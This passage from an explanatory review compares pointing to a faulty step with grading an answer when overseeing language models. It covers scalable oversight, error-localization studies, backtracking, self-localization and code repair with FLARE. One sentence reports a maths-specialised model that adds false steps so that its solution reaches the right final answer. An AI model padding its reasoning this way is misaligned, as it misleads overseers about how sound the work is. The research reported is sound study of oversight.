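# Pointing to the Problem or Grading the Answer: Two Kinds of Feedback for Overseeing Capable AI Models

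## Two kinds of feedback: where to look and how good the answer is

Feedback on an artificial intelligence (AI) model's work can grade it or point to a place in it. A pass mark, a score and a thumbs-down are grades. A pointer, such as "check the third paragraph", directs the model to one part of its answer and leaves the model to fix it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, receive both kinds of feedback in training and in daily use. People who oversee these models need to know which kind works better, and this is harder to determine when the model knows more about the task than they do.

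### One wrong solution, four responses

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are not multiples of 2, 3 or 5. It writes a 20-step solution and gets 267, but the right answer is 266. The first 13 steps are sound. In step 14, the model divides 1,000 by 15, gets 66.67 and rounds up to 67, although the range contains only 66 multiples of 15. The later steps carry this error through to the final answer. An overseer, the person or model that gives the feedback, could respond in four ways.

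| Response | What the model reads | What it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Wrong." | Finding the fault, understanding it, repairing it |
| Pointer | "Look at step 14." | Understanding the fault and repairing it |
| Explanation | "A count of multiples has to round down." | Applying the reason to the solution |
| Correction | "Step 14 should give 66, so the answer is 266." | Nothing, for this problem |

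A verdict marks an answer as correct or incorrect, scores it, or ranks it against another, without showing where any fault lies. A pointer, or attention-directing feedback, identifies a step, line, passage or image region without giving the right answer. ("Attention" has its everyday meaning here and doesn't refer to the mechanism in language models.) An explanation gives the reason something is wrong, and a correction supplies the right answer or the repaired part. Written comments on an answer, usually called a critique, may contain any combination of these.

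Feedback normally combines different kinds of information. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), an experiment with human learners, the simpler feedback told participants whether their equation was correct and showed them their own answer and the correct equation. This gave them a verdict and a correction but did not point to the error. The richer feedback added an explanation and a labelled diagram.

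The contrast between pointing and grading has no settled name. Researchers who study reasoning errors use the term "error localization", which usually means finding the earliest mistaken step. Those who train models on step-by-step labels use "process supervision". *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) contrasts this with outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final result. A label on a single step grades that step, but it also shows where to look within the whole solution. Other work uses the term "critique", and education researchers use "cue" for a mark that draws a learner's eye to part of a picture.

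In *Let Me Teach You*, Borges, Tandon and colleagues (2023) surveyed this scattered vocabulary and criticized designers of feedback for language models for relying on intuition about what helps. They turned to research on teaching, where Kulhavy and Stock (1989) had split feedback into verification (right or wrong) and elaboration (everything else, including pointers, explanations and corrections). Borges and colleagues' own scheme has four classes of content: the learner's status, the goal, instructions for the next attempt, and peripheral information. It counts both a verdict and a note of where the mistake is as learner status. Neither scheme therefore puts "wrong", "wrong at step 14" and "step 14 should give 66" in three separate classes.

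### Training on verdicts, and who can give them

After a model has learned from a large body of text, much of its further training relies on judgments of its output. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. For chat assistants, the scores usually start from human preferences. People compare two answers and mark the better one, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices and then scores new answers in bulk. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Borges and colleagues point out that a preference for one answer over another gives little information about the quality of either, or about how to improve them.

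For mathematics and code, an automatic check can replace the human. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) describes the standard form of training with such checks, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward is zero until the end, when the finished answer receives a final reward, often just pass or fail.

One widely used recipe samples a group of attempts at the same problem and scores each against the group's average. If the attempts all fail or all succeed, each one equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. With N attempts and a success probability of p, the chance of this is pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ, a formula that Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, give for groups of revised attempts. For eight attempts at a problem that the model solves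 half the time, the chance is under 1%. For a problem that it solves once in a hundred tries, the chance is about 92%, so the model rarely learns anything from verdicts on the problems where it most needs help.

All of this assumes that someone or something can give the verdict. A three-line program can do so for the counting problem. But for a long proof in an unfamiliar field, or a change that touches forty files, the overseer may have no check to run and may know too little to judge by reading. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces two definitions of the term, one from 2016 (using a limited amount of human oversight effectively) and one from 2022 (supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the relevant skills). It also reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using the field's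 protocols in production. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) states the requirement more sharply, saying that oversight has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes the further difficulty that an agent can act faster than a person can review.

A weaker overseer who has to judge answers will get some judgements wrong, perhaps systematically. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing methods demand too much of such an overseer, because they require labels, preferences or final judgements on complete answers. They propose asking the overseer only for a direction for revision, such as a missing condition or a boundary case to check.

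### How many bits each response carries

Information theory gives a rough measure of what each response could tell the model. One bit is the information that settles a question with two equally likely answers. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a right-or-wrong verdict on it carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The information in a verdict peaks at 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time and falls to about 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. The essay *bits per sample* uses this to explain why training on verdicts works best on problems of medium difficulty. Naming one of 20 equally likely steps gives log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

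The figure of 4.3 bits assumes that the model already knows its solution is wrong and considers every step equally likely to be the faulty one. If half of all solutions are wrong, and the overseer either names the faulty step or reports no fault, the average message carries 1 + ½ × 4.3, or about 3.2 bits, including 1 bit for whether the solution is correct. A model that already gave step 14 a 50% chance of being the faulty one learns only 1 bit when the overseer names that step.

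Verdicts provide little information, even over a whole training run. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article on efficient training by the AI company Thinking Machines, counts one bit per attempt, so a run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supplies 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that learned from 5.3 million attempts, received at most 5.3 million bits. *On-Policy Distillation*, also by Thinking Machines, compares this kind of feedback to playing chess without a coach, where the player learns after each game whether they won or lost but isn't told which move lost it.

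Errors reduce the information that feedback carries, so richer feedback isn't always better. If a pointer identifies the right step half the time and otherwise lands at random on one of the other 19, its information drops from 4.3 bits to 1.2, and the model gains even that much only if it accounts for how unreliable the pointer is. A model that always follows the pointer will make half its revisions to steps that were correct. Verdicts also lose information when they are unreliable. A verdict that is right 80% of the time, on attempts with an even chance of success, carries 0.28 bits. *Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026), which gave small models structured feedback on physics problems, observed that feedback targeting the wrong source of failure could introduce new errors.

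The learner must also be able to use the feedback it receives. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) distinguishes between delivered and usable information, and *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) shows why this matters. When the transcript included a failed call to a software tool and its error message, all six small models in the experiment became more likely to write exactly the same call again. Most of the effect came from the text of the call, which the models tended to copy, and little came from the error message.

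In training too, a signal can contain many bits without showing where the problem is. Self-distillation trains a model to answer without a piece of feedback as it would have answered with it. This produces a signal on every token, the small unit of text that a model reads and writes. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* examined where that signal was strongest in code generation. In 45 to 71% of cases, it was strongest on text unrelated to the program's logic, such as comments. The token with the strongest signal was the primary cause of the failure in only 1.1 to 8.9% of cases.

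### The case for pointers

The hypothesis in favour of pointers has two parts. The first is that a capable model often knows how to fix its mistake and lacks only the information that a particular step needs fixing. The second is that working out the fix itself should teach the model something it can apply to other problems, whereas it can simply copy a correction. Jin and colleagues rely on the first part when they argue that a critic can help a stronger model make better use of its own knowledge, but the second part needs separate evidence.

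*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) gives mathematical support for the first part. It considers a learner that must find a hidden sequence of L correct steps, choosing each from |S| candidates, and bounds a measure of the search's difficulty under four kinds of feedback. If the learner is told only whether the whole sequence is right, the measure grows as |S|ᴸ, because in the worst case the learner has to try every sequence. If the learner is told the index of the first wrong step, it can find the steps one at a time, and the measure grows as |S| × L. With a correction of the first mistake, the measure grows as L, and with the full solution it is constant. For 20 steps with ten candidates each, these are 10²⁰, 200, 20 and 1, up to constant factors.

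The reduction from an exponential to a product is the strongest formal argument for feedback that locates the error, but it depends on several conditions. The feedback must be unbiased, and the learner must be able to interpret it. The feedback must also identify the *first* wrong step, which confirms that every earlier step is correct. A casual "look at step 14" doesn't confirm that. The argument also assumes that the learner searches blindly. A real model has strong priors about which steps are plausible, and it may find the faulty one unaided once it is told that a fault exists.

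Experiments with a real model suggest that it often cannot fix a wrong answer when told only that the answer is wrong. *Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had been trained by reinforcement learning on verdicts and still failed about 29% of its training questions in all four attempts. When the model revised its solutions after being told only that they were incorrect, it fixed 7.05% of those questions. Adding the correct final answer did not help (6.88%), but a step-by-step critique written by a model raised the figure to 55.37%. The critique combined pointers, explanations and a verdict, so the improvement cannot be attributed to pointing alone.

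### The case for verdicts

Verdicts are easier to produce than pointers. A test suite or a comparison with a known answer can grade millions of attempts, and anyone can rerun the check and dispute the result. For pointers, *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes manual step labels as reliable but expensive. Less expensive methods mostly infer the quality of a step from the final outcome, so they still rely on a verdict. Finding the earliest error is hard even for specialised models, according to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026). In open-ended work, there may be no agreed steps to label.

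Verdicts have worked despite carrying few bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats this as a puzzle, and *bits per sample* offers part of an answer, which is that the bits in a verdict concern success at the task, while much of what a model absorbs from ordinary text does not. However, a final grade can reward a lucky answer reached by bad reasoning, an objection that OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* raised against outcome supervision.

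Pointers alone, however good, also give a model no way to determine when it has finished. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models in a loop of attempt, feedback and revision that ended when an attempt passed. They also classified 842 revisions by how fully each one addressed the feedback. In 44%, the model addressed every point. Many of these revisions still failed because the model, while fixing one part, broke a requirement that the earlier version had met, an error that only a check of the whole answer catches.

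A bare verdict can be enough for a model to fix its answer. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 17 to 26 percentage points more coding problems when it saw its earlier attempts and was told they had failed than when it made the same number of independent attempts. For two other models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the difference was at most 3.3 points. Yen and colleagues attribute Sonnet's gain to its ability to work out why its code failed. If that explanation is right, how much a pointer helps depends on how much the overseer can see that the model would not have found alone, which may be almost nothing for a strong model on a familiar kind of task.

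### Who receives the feedback, and what lasts

Feedback can go not only to the model but also to the human who judges its work, such as a code reviewer or a fact-checker. A pointer helps that person reach a verdict. It might come from a second model's critique or from a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate, for example, whether a claim is likely to be false.

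The risks of a pointer depend on who receives it. A model that follows a bad pointer may spoil a good answer. A person may over-rely on an assistant and make an error they would not have made alone, or may inspect the highlighted line and neglect the rest. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* argues that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a judge interprets it, so true statements do not fully protect against these risks. Evidence that models revise well from pointers therefore does not show that people judge well with them.

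A model can also repair an answer without learning from it. Transfer means better performance on new problems after the feedback has stopped. In near transfer, the new problems have the same structure as the practised ones. For example, the model that once rounded up now has to count the numbers up to 5,000 that are not multiples of 3, 7 or 11. In far transfer, the problems differ more. For example, a delivery plan might require the number of full crates in a shipment, with no mention of multiples. The second part of the hypothesis in favour of pointers is a claim about transfer, so success at repair does not establish it. Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning over several turns, with feedback between them, improved a model's second attempts but barely improved its first ones. They had to design training objectives specifically to improve first attempts.

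The conclusions we can draw from a study about pointers and verdicts depend on what its signal contained, who could have supplied it, what the researchers compared it with, and whether they measured transfer. Another comparison by Yen and colleagues shows why all four matter. They gave five models 30 tasks each that required specialised knowledge, graded the answers against a rubric of requirements, and measured what share of the requirements failed at first were met in the best later attempt. That share was 36.5% when the models made independent fresh attempts, 34.4% when they were told only that they had failed, 36.8% when they received critiques from a model that could not see the rubric, and 73.8% when the critiques came from a model that could see it.

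The comparison does not isolate the effect of pointing to the problem, because the successful critiques could both name the unmet requirement and suggest a fix. The apparent advantage of detailed feedback over grading also depended on critiques that only a critic with the rubric could write. An overseer who knows less than the model is closer to the critic without the rubric, whose comments did about as well as letting the model start over. Each revision was also for the same task that had prompted the feedback, so the results don't show whether any model would have done better on the next task.

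## Reasoning errors: telling a model which step went wrong

When a model reasons in separate steps, an overseer can point to the step that went wrong. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues used such steps to measure a model's ability to find a mistake separately from its ability to correct one when told where it is. Earlier work on self-correction had mostly measured the two together. The models in the study are now several generations old, but later studies still build on its method.

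Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions, or traces, that Google's PaLM 2 model wrote for five kinds of puzzle: sorting words alphabetically, keeping track of shuffled objects, making logical deductions, doing multistep arithmetic, and closing sequences of brackets (a task called Dyck languages). For the first four tasks, at least three people read each trace and marked the first step that contained a logical error. A program did most of the marking for the brackets. In one trace, the model is sorting four words and leaves out one of them, "hypochlorite", at the fourth step. Most of the mistakes are this obvious, and annotators with no special training agreed almost perfectly on where they were.

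The language models of the time did much worse. GPT-4, which scored highest, identified the right step or correctly reported no mistake in 52.9% of traces when it judged each step in turn, and in 39.8% when it read the whole trace at once. PaLM 2 scored at most 24.7% on traces it had written itself. Judging each step separately also produced more false alarms on traces without mistakes, probably because each extra check was another chance to wrongly flag a step.

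### Cutting the solution at the mistake

To test repair on its own, Tyen and colleagues took the location from the human labels and used a procedure called backtracking:

1. The model writes a solution at temperature 0, a setting with almost no randomness.
2. The label supplies the position of the first mistake. If there is none, the solution stands.
3. The system discards that step and everything after it. The model then writes the step again at temperature 1, which adds randomness, in up to eight versions.
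4. The system picks a version that differs from the original step, because the model often just repeats itself.
5. The model writes the remaining steps at temperature 0.

The system uses the pointer only to decide where to cut the model's reasoning, and the model never sees a message such as "look at step 4". The label marks the *first* mistake, as in the formal argument by Xu and colleagues, so the model restarts from sound work. A comparison run used the same procedure with randomly chosen locations.

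| Task | Average steps | Wrong answers fixed: true / random location | Right answers spoiled: true / random location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.5% / 11.8% | 11.1% / 15.6% |
| Shuffled objects | 5.4 | 43.9% / 20.4% | 6.7% / 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.9% / 21.6% | 11.4% / 13.3% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0% / 10.6% | 0% / 8.9% |
| Brackets | 24.5 | 18.1% / 5.2% | 6.8% / 15.9% |

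The true location fixed more wrong answers on every task. Its advantage was proportionally largest on the brackets, where a random guess among some 25 steps rarely lands in the right place. Some right answers suffered even with the true location, because a trace can contain a mistake and still end correctly. This matters for a model that is already good. By the paper's own arithmetic, backtracking would raise accuracy on shuffled objects from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower it from 99% to 92.8%. (The losses are rough estimates, since most tasks had only 45 traces with right answers.)

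The experiment shows that a correct pointer works better than a random one. It doesn't show that a pointer works better than a verdict, because no condition had the model start again after learning that its answer was wrong. The random condition also didn't hold the verdict constant, since a random draw could be "no mistake" and leave a wrong answer unchanged.

Human labels are rarely available in practice, so Tyen and colleagues also simulated classifiers of varying accuracy by mixing true mistake locations with random ones. On most tasks, backtracking became effective once the location was right about 60 to 70% of the time. They then trained a real classifier, a small version of PaLM 2, on four of the tasks and tested it on the fifth. It located between 6% and 38% of mistakes correctly, depending on the task. It did better than the much larger PaLM 2 did with prompting alone on four of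 the five tasks. Tyen's blog post *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* (2024) called the result very promising. But even the best score, 38%, was well below the 60 to 70% needed in the simulations, and the paper reports no backtracking with the trained classifier.

### When a pointer beats starting again

The experiment doesn't compare telling a model where its first error is with telling it only that its answer is wrong, but a simple calculation can illustrate the difference. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, each step is right with probability 0.95, and the answer is right only if every step is. A model told only that its answer is wrong starts again and succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the model is correctly told that its first error was at step 15, it can keep the first 14 steps and rewrite the last six, succeeding with probability 0.95⁶, or 74%.

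The second route also takes fewer steps. Three such rewrites take 18 steps in total, less than one fresh attempt, and at least one of the three succeeds 98% of the time. A verdict is still needed to identify which one succeeded.

Now suppose the pointer is right with probability q, and that a wrong pointer always names a step after the real error. The error then stays in the part that the model keeps, and the new attempt is bound to fail. Pointing beats starting again when

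q × 0.95⁶ > 0.95²⁰, which means q > 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%.

For an error at step k, the threshold is 0.95ᵏ⁻¹, because the pointer helps only by sparing the model from having to redo the k − 1 sound steps correctly. If the error is at step 3, the pointer has to be right more than 90% of the time, since a restart puts only two sound steps at risk. At step 19, the threshold falls to 40%. It stays the same if the faulty step is unusually hard, because the model has to get that step right either way.

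Some wrong pointers do much more harm than others. If the overseer names step 10 when the error is at step 15, the steps the model keeps are all correct. The model then has 11 steps to write and succeeds 57% of the time, which is worse than the 74% it achieves when the overseer names step 15 but better than restarting. An overseer who is unsure where the error is should therefore err toward naming an earlier step.

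### Locating the mistake since 2023

The 2023 result did not show whether models missed mistakes because they could not solve the problems. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested this by giving models the reference solution. On a set of school-level word problems, GPT-4o's accuracy at finding the first wrong step rose from 54.5% to 63.6%. On harder competition-style problems, it rose only from 39.3% to 43.7%. Whether a model could solve a problem had little bearing on whether it could find the error in someone else's solution.

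The task was difficult partly because the reference solution often took a different route from the student's. When the models first rewrote the reference to follow the student's method, most of them improved further, and GPT-4o reached 49.4% on the harder set. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialised in mathematics, got worse. It tended to leave the student's first error in place and then add false steps later to force the right final answer.

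When a student had misunderstood the question, models tended to name a step well after the misunderstanding. In the 20-step example, pointing too late like this ruins the next attempt.

Results from 2026 are considerably better, although on different material. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, asked GPT-5.4 to find the first error in mathematical proofs or to confirm that there was none. It was exactly right on 72.3% of 350 olympiad-level proofs and 75.0% of 200 university-level ones. These proofs are much harder than sorting four words, so the rise from GPT-4's 52.9% probably understates the progress. A longer procedure scored 81.4% and 84.5% on the same two sets. It split each proof into small inferences, translated the suspicious ones into Lean (a language in which a computer can check proofs), and used Lean's result only where the translation kept the original meaning.

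Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, found models less reliable at checking 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning effort, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. The figure fell to 55.1% when its stated location and reasons also had to match those of expert annotators. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore had wrong or incomplete grounds, so it was better at recognizing that a proof was invalid than at identifying where and why. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 37.9% of the invalid proofs but accepted 96.4% of the valid ones. The test was hard because Kong and colleagues kept the proofs on which a checking model's repeated judgments had disagreed.

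They also questioned the practice of marking only the first error. Model-written proofs often contain a small slip, such as a notational one, before the flaw that invalidates the argument. Pointing to the first error in such a proof would be accurate, but it would direct the model to the slip instead of the fatal flaw. Their annotators therefore marked fatal and recoverable errors separately.

Unfamiliar material remains a weak point. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that the errors a step-by-step checker missed in 21 research-grade proofs were false claims, presented in a rigorous-looking form, about mathematics the model did not know. An overseer who knows less than whoever wrote the proof is in much the same position.

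Even so, researchers now use models for some of this work. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 identifies the earliest wrong step in each solution, a job done mostly by teams of human annotators for BIG-Bench Mistake. The model is given the reference solution, which an overseer of new work would not have.

### Models that point at their own mistakes

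If a model can find its own faulty step, an overseer may only need to say whether the answer is right. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a method called Thought-ICS. The model writes its reasoning one short paragraph at a time, each containing a single observation, calculation or deduction. If a check finds the answer wrong, the model names the first faulty paragraph. The system cuts the reasoning there and the model continues from that point, for up to ten rounds.

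The first experiment checked each answer against the known one, so the model was reliably told whether its answer was right but not where the error was. Average accuracy rose by 15 to 31 percentage points across six sets of questions and eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. The same procedure fixed fewer answers when the reasoning was ordinary unbroken text and the model had to quote the faulty passage. More than a quarter of those attempts to locate the error failed outright, often because the quotation did not match the text, compared with under 1% when the steps were numbered.

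The improvement does not measure the value of pointing alone, because a model that gets ten tries and a reliable check after each one will improve somewhat wherever it restarts. This is especially true on multiple-choice questions, which made up three of the six sets. The sampling baseline took a majority vote over ten answers without checking any of them. Fresh attempts with the same check after each one would have been a closer comparison.

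One of the paper's examples shows what can happen when a model blames a step that comes after the real error. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had to find the distance between two parallel lines, and it chose an unsound method at step 3. After learning that its answer was wrong, it blamed step 4, so its second attempt kept the unsound method and was also wrong. The model then identified step 3 as the error, switched to the standard formula and got the right answer, 7.

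Over all the runs, continuing from a sound beginning succeeded 2.7 times as often as continuing from one that still contained the error. A consensus of three Claude models, not human labels, determined which beginnings counted as sound. A late pointer is therefore less harmful than assumed in the earlier calculation. With this ratio, the threshold for an error at step 15 falls from 49% to about 19%. That is probably too generous, because the problems on which a model finds its error are also likely to be easier to fix.

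In a second experiment, the models had no outside help. Each one wrote questions to test its own solution, answered them without looking at the solution, and then judged whether the solution was right. Samanta and colleagues compared a version that kept only the location of the suspected error with one that also kept the model's reasoning, so that it could read why its answer looked wrong and where the error seemed to start. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

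| Model | Location only | With reasoning carried forward |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3B | +3.1 | −0.4 |
| LLaMA-8B | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| LLaMA-70B | +3.0 | +3.9 |
| Qwen-7B | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-14B | +2.2 | +1.9 |
| Qwen-32B | +1.5 | +3.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +8.1 | +15.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.0 | +22.2 |

This comes close to comparing a bare pointer with a pointer plus an explanation. Adding the explanation nearly doubled the gain for GPT-OSS-120B, but for the smallest models it didn't help or made results worse, perhaps because their explanations were often wrong. LLaMA-3B flagged 54% of its wrong answers and objected to 24% of its right ones, while GPT-OSS-120B flagged 85% and objected to 4%. The model also used the carried reasoning when it chose the location, so some of the gain may come from better pointers rather than from the explanation.

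Two details limit what we can conclude from the +22.2 gain. The GPT-OSS models ran with their usual hidden reasoning switched off, so part of the gain may replace what they would otherwise have worked out before answering. Also, a simpler method, in which the model criticises its whole answer and rewrites it from scratch, came within 2.4 points of locating the step for GPT-OSS-120B, a difference that could be chance. Locating the step had a clearer advantage for LLaMA-70B and Qwen-32B, at 3.7 points each.

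For each problem, GPT-OSS-120B wrote about 10,200 tokens to decide whether its answer was right, 400 to locate the error and 300 to rewrite the solution. Deciding whether the answer was right was also the weak part of the process. In a related version of the check, models became steadily worse over successive rounds at recognising answers that were already correct.

### Whether models act on good feedback

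A model can be told accurately which step went wrong and still fail to correct its answer. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at a problem, with feedback after each failure, and compared three levels of detail. At the lowest level, the model learned only that its answer was wrong. At the next, the model itself wrote a reflection on its error with the correct answer in view. At the highest, a stronger model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the reflection. In both cases, the model writing the reflection was instructed to say which step was wrong and how to reach the right answer, without giving that answer away. A filter masked the answer if the reflection included it anyway.

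More detailed feedback helped. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% with the best feedback, 26.7 points more than with bare verdicts. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so that gain is eight problems. The gain on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 10.6 points. Because the reflections combined a pointer with an explanation and advice, the study cannot show which part produced the gains.

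All the models nonetheless levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached if they had used all the feedback. The researchers used another model, o4-mini, to classify the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, still failed after ten rounds on four of the test sets. They attributed 62.8 to 100% of these failures to resistance, meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but the model did not incorporate it. They attributed at most 30.8% to poor feedback. o4-mini agreed with human annotators on 96% of a sample.

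Those percentages are shares of the failures that remained at the end, so they don't mean that models ignore most feedback. A model that solved nearly everything could still have a resistance share of 100%. "Resistance" can also reflect a lack of ability, since a model may interpret the feedback on its multiplication correctly and still be unable to get the right answer. On an artificial task that applied the rules of base-16 multiplication to ordinary numbers, no model exceeded 20% accuracy after ten rounds.

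The researchers ruled out most of the causes they considered. Resistance did not correlate with the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps, and different models got stuck on different questions. Sampling 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Much stronger models have appeared since, and Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested some of them on a simpler kind of task in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (late 2026). They asked 19 models to write text under rules a program could check, such as an exact word count, required words in set positions, or a ban on certain words. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation. For length, it gave the current count, the target and the number of words to add or remove. The feedback contained a verdict, a pointer and the exact size of the error,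 and all of it was correct.

Average success within eight revisions ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Between these extremes, model size did not predict success well. Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8%, ahead of several much larger models, and it still led three models of similar or larger size by at least 42 points when they started from the same drafts. One Qwen3 model typically left its word count unchanged whether it was asked to cut ten words or add twenty.

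So the best models now almost never fail to act on complete feedback in this kind of task. But the task requires counting words rather than reasoning, and an exact list of violations leaves little to work out. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* did not test whether the same models would also use nearly every hint about a flawed argument.

The weaker models tended to get stuck repeating themselves. Depending on the kind of rule, 79 to 90% of failed runs contained an exact repeat of an earlier draft. When the researchers deleted the earlier conversation and kept only the current draft and its feedback, two small models escaped the repetition more often, by 42 and 49 percentage points, but their final success rose by only 11 and 5 points.

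### Removing the faulty text

Deleting old messages still leaves the faulty draft in the model's context. In the method from *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the user edits the wrong sentence inside the model's answer and deletes whatever depended on it, and the model continues from there. This resembles backtracking, except that the user writes the replacement step.

The experiment tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-5-mini stood in for the user. It had the correct answer and wrote a critique that identified the earliest serious error and suggested a fix. In the ordinary condition, the model read this critique as a new message. In the in-place condition, a second agent turned the critique into an edit to the model's answer. A third condition, run on two of the models, put the edited answer in a new message and kept the old conversation, to separate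 the effect of the edit from the effect of a clean context.

On GPQA, Gemma 3 4B reached 27.0% after ten turns with ordinary messages, 51.6% with the edit in a message and 53.2% with the edit in place, so almost all of its gain came from the edit. On hard mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B reached 86.2% with ordinary messages, 85.8% with the edit in a message and 92.8% with the edit in place, so its gain came entirely from the clean context. Choi and colleagues describe the edit's benefit as localization, but the edit also put a corrected sentence into the answer, so it combined a pointer with a correction.

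Another of their tests used feedback that came closer to only pointing out the error. In a logic puzzle about who lives in which house, the full feedback might be that the person in House 1 is Eric, not Alice. The reduced version was only that the person is not Alice, which identifies the error without giving the correct name. Editing in place still worked better than sending a message, which fits the explanation that models tend to copy their earlier mistakes when these remain in view. *Feedback That Backfires* found the same tendency with failed tool calls.

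Editing a model's text directly requires the overseer to know how to fix an error, while pointing to the error does not. Fifteen researchers used direct editing to revise model-written summaries of papers they knew well. They rated it better than sending messages on every measure, including fatigue, and rated a mixture of the two highest. But they complained that direct editing made poor use of the model's ability when they did not know how to fix a passage themselves. An overseer who knows less than the model will often have this problem.

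## Code repair: the suspicious line against the failed test

For code, an overseer can easily get a verdict by running the program against tests. The report of a failed test also gives the input, the expected output, the actual output and any error message, but it often doesn't show which line is at fault. Programmers call the search for that line fault localization. In *FLARE*, Yao, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of information by giving a language model the test report, a suspicious line, or both.

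### How FLARE picks a line

FLARE gets its pointers from a small separate model, which Yao and colleagues trained on 10,504 buggy programs by 11 language models. Each program came with a label for the first faulty token and with the probability that its author model had assigned to every token. Language models tend to be less confident where they write a bug, so these probabilities help to locate it. Repair then works as follows:

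1. The language model writes a program, and FLARE runs it on the task's public tests. If it passes them all, the process stops.
2. FLARE divides a failed program into lexical units, such as names, operators and keywords. It multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each unit to get one confidence value.
3. The small model scores each unit for suspicion, using the unit itself, its type, the confidence value and the rest of the program.
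4. Each line takes the score of its most suspicious unit. Taking the average worked less well, probably because one bad unit gets lost among many sound ones.
5. The language model receives the task, the failed program, the test report and the most suspicious line, with a note that this line may be relevant. It then rewrites the whole program.

The cycle runs for up to five rounds. Hidden tests, which are not used during the repair, determine whether the final program counts as correct.

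In one task, a program had to choose foods within a calorie budget so that the smallest of three vitamin totals was as large as possible. The model's first attempt found the best total for each vitamin separately, which in effect used the whole budget three times. The test report showed that the answer was wrong but not why. FLARE ranked the line that set up a separate table for each vitamin as most suspicious, and the model switched to choosing a single set of foods. With three other revision methods, it kept optimizing each vitamin separately.

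FLARE's pointer is often wrong. One of the researchers marked the first faulty line in 100 failed programs, and FLARE's top choice matched it in 67% of them, compared with 51% when a language model was asked directly for the faulty line. A wrong line should do less damage here than in the backtracking experiments with reasoning steps, where the model had to keep everything before the named step, because FLARE's language model can ignore the hint and change any other line.

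### The line, the test report, or both

Yao and colleagues ran the comparison with GPT-4o-mini on 175 competition problems from LiveCodeBench and 1,140 practical tasks from BigCodeBench. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, with one or ten candidate revisions per round.

| In the prompt | LiveCodeBench, one | BigCodeBench, one | LiveCodeBench, ten | BigCodeBench, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
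| No revision | 44.00 | 36.23 | – | – |
| Test report only | 50.29 | 53.77 | 58.29 | 59.47 |
| Suspicious line only | 50.86 | 50.35 | 55.43 | 58.42 |
| Both | 54.86 | 58.51 | 65.14 | 69.65 |

With one candidate, the suspicious line and the test report did about equally well on LiveCodeBench, differing by only one task (0.57 points). On BigCodeBench, the test report solved 39 more tasks than the line. With ten candidates, the test report was ahead on both sets. Combining the two signals beat the better single signal by at least 4 points in every column, so each provided information that the other lacked.

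This is not a clean comparison of a pointer with a verdict. The line-only prompt still states that the program failed one or more tests. The tests also still decide when to stop and, with ten candidates, which revision to keep. The line-only condition therefore combines a pointer with a verdict. The test report, for its part, gives the correct output for one input, and its error message may name a line. No condition gave the model only a verdict, so the experiment can't show how much the suspicious line adds to "wrong". (An experiment with physics students, covered later, does cross pointers with verdicts.)

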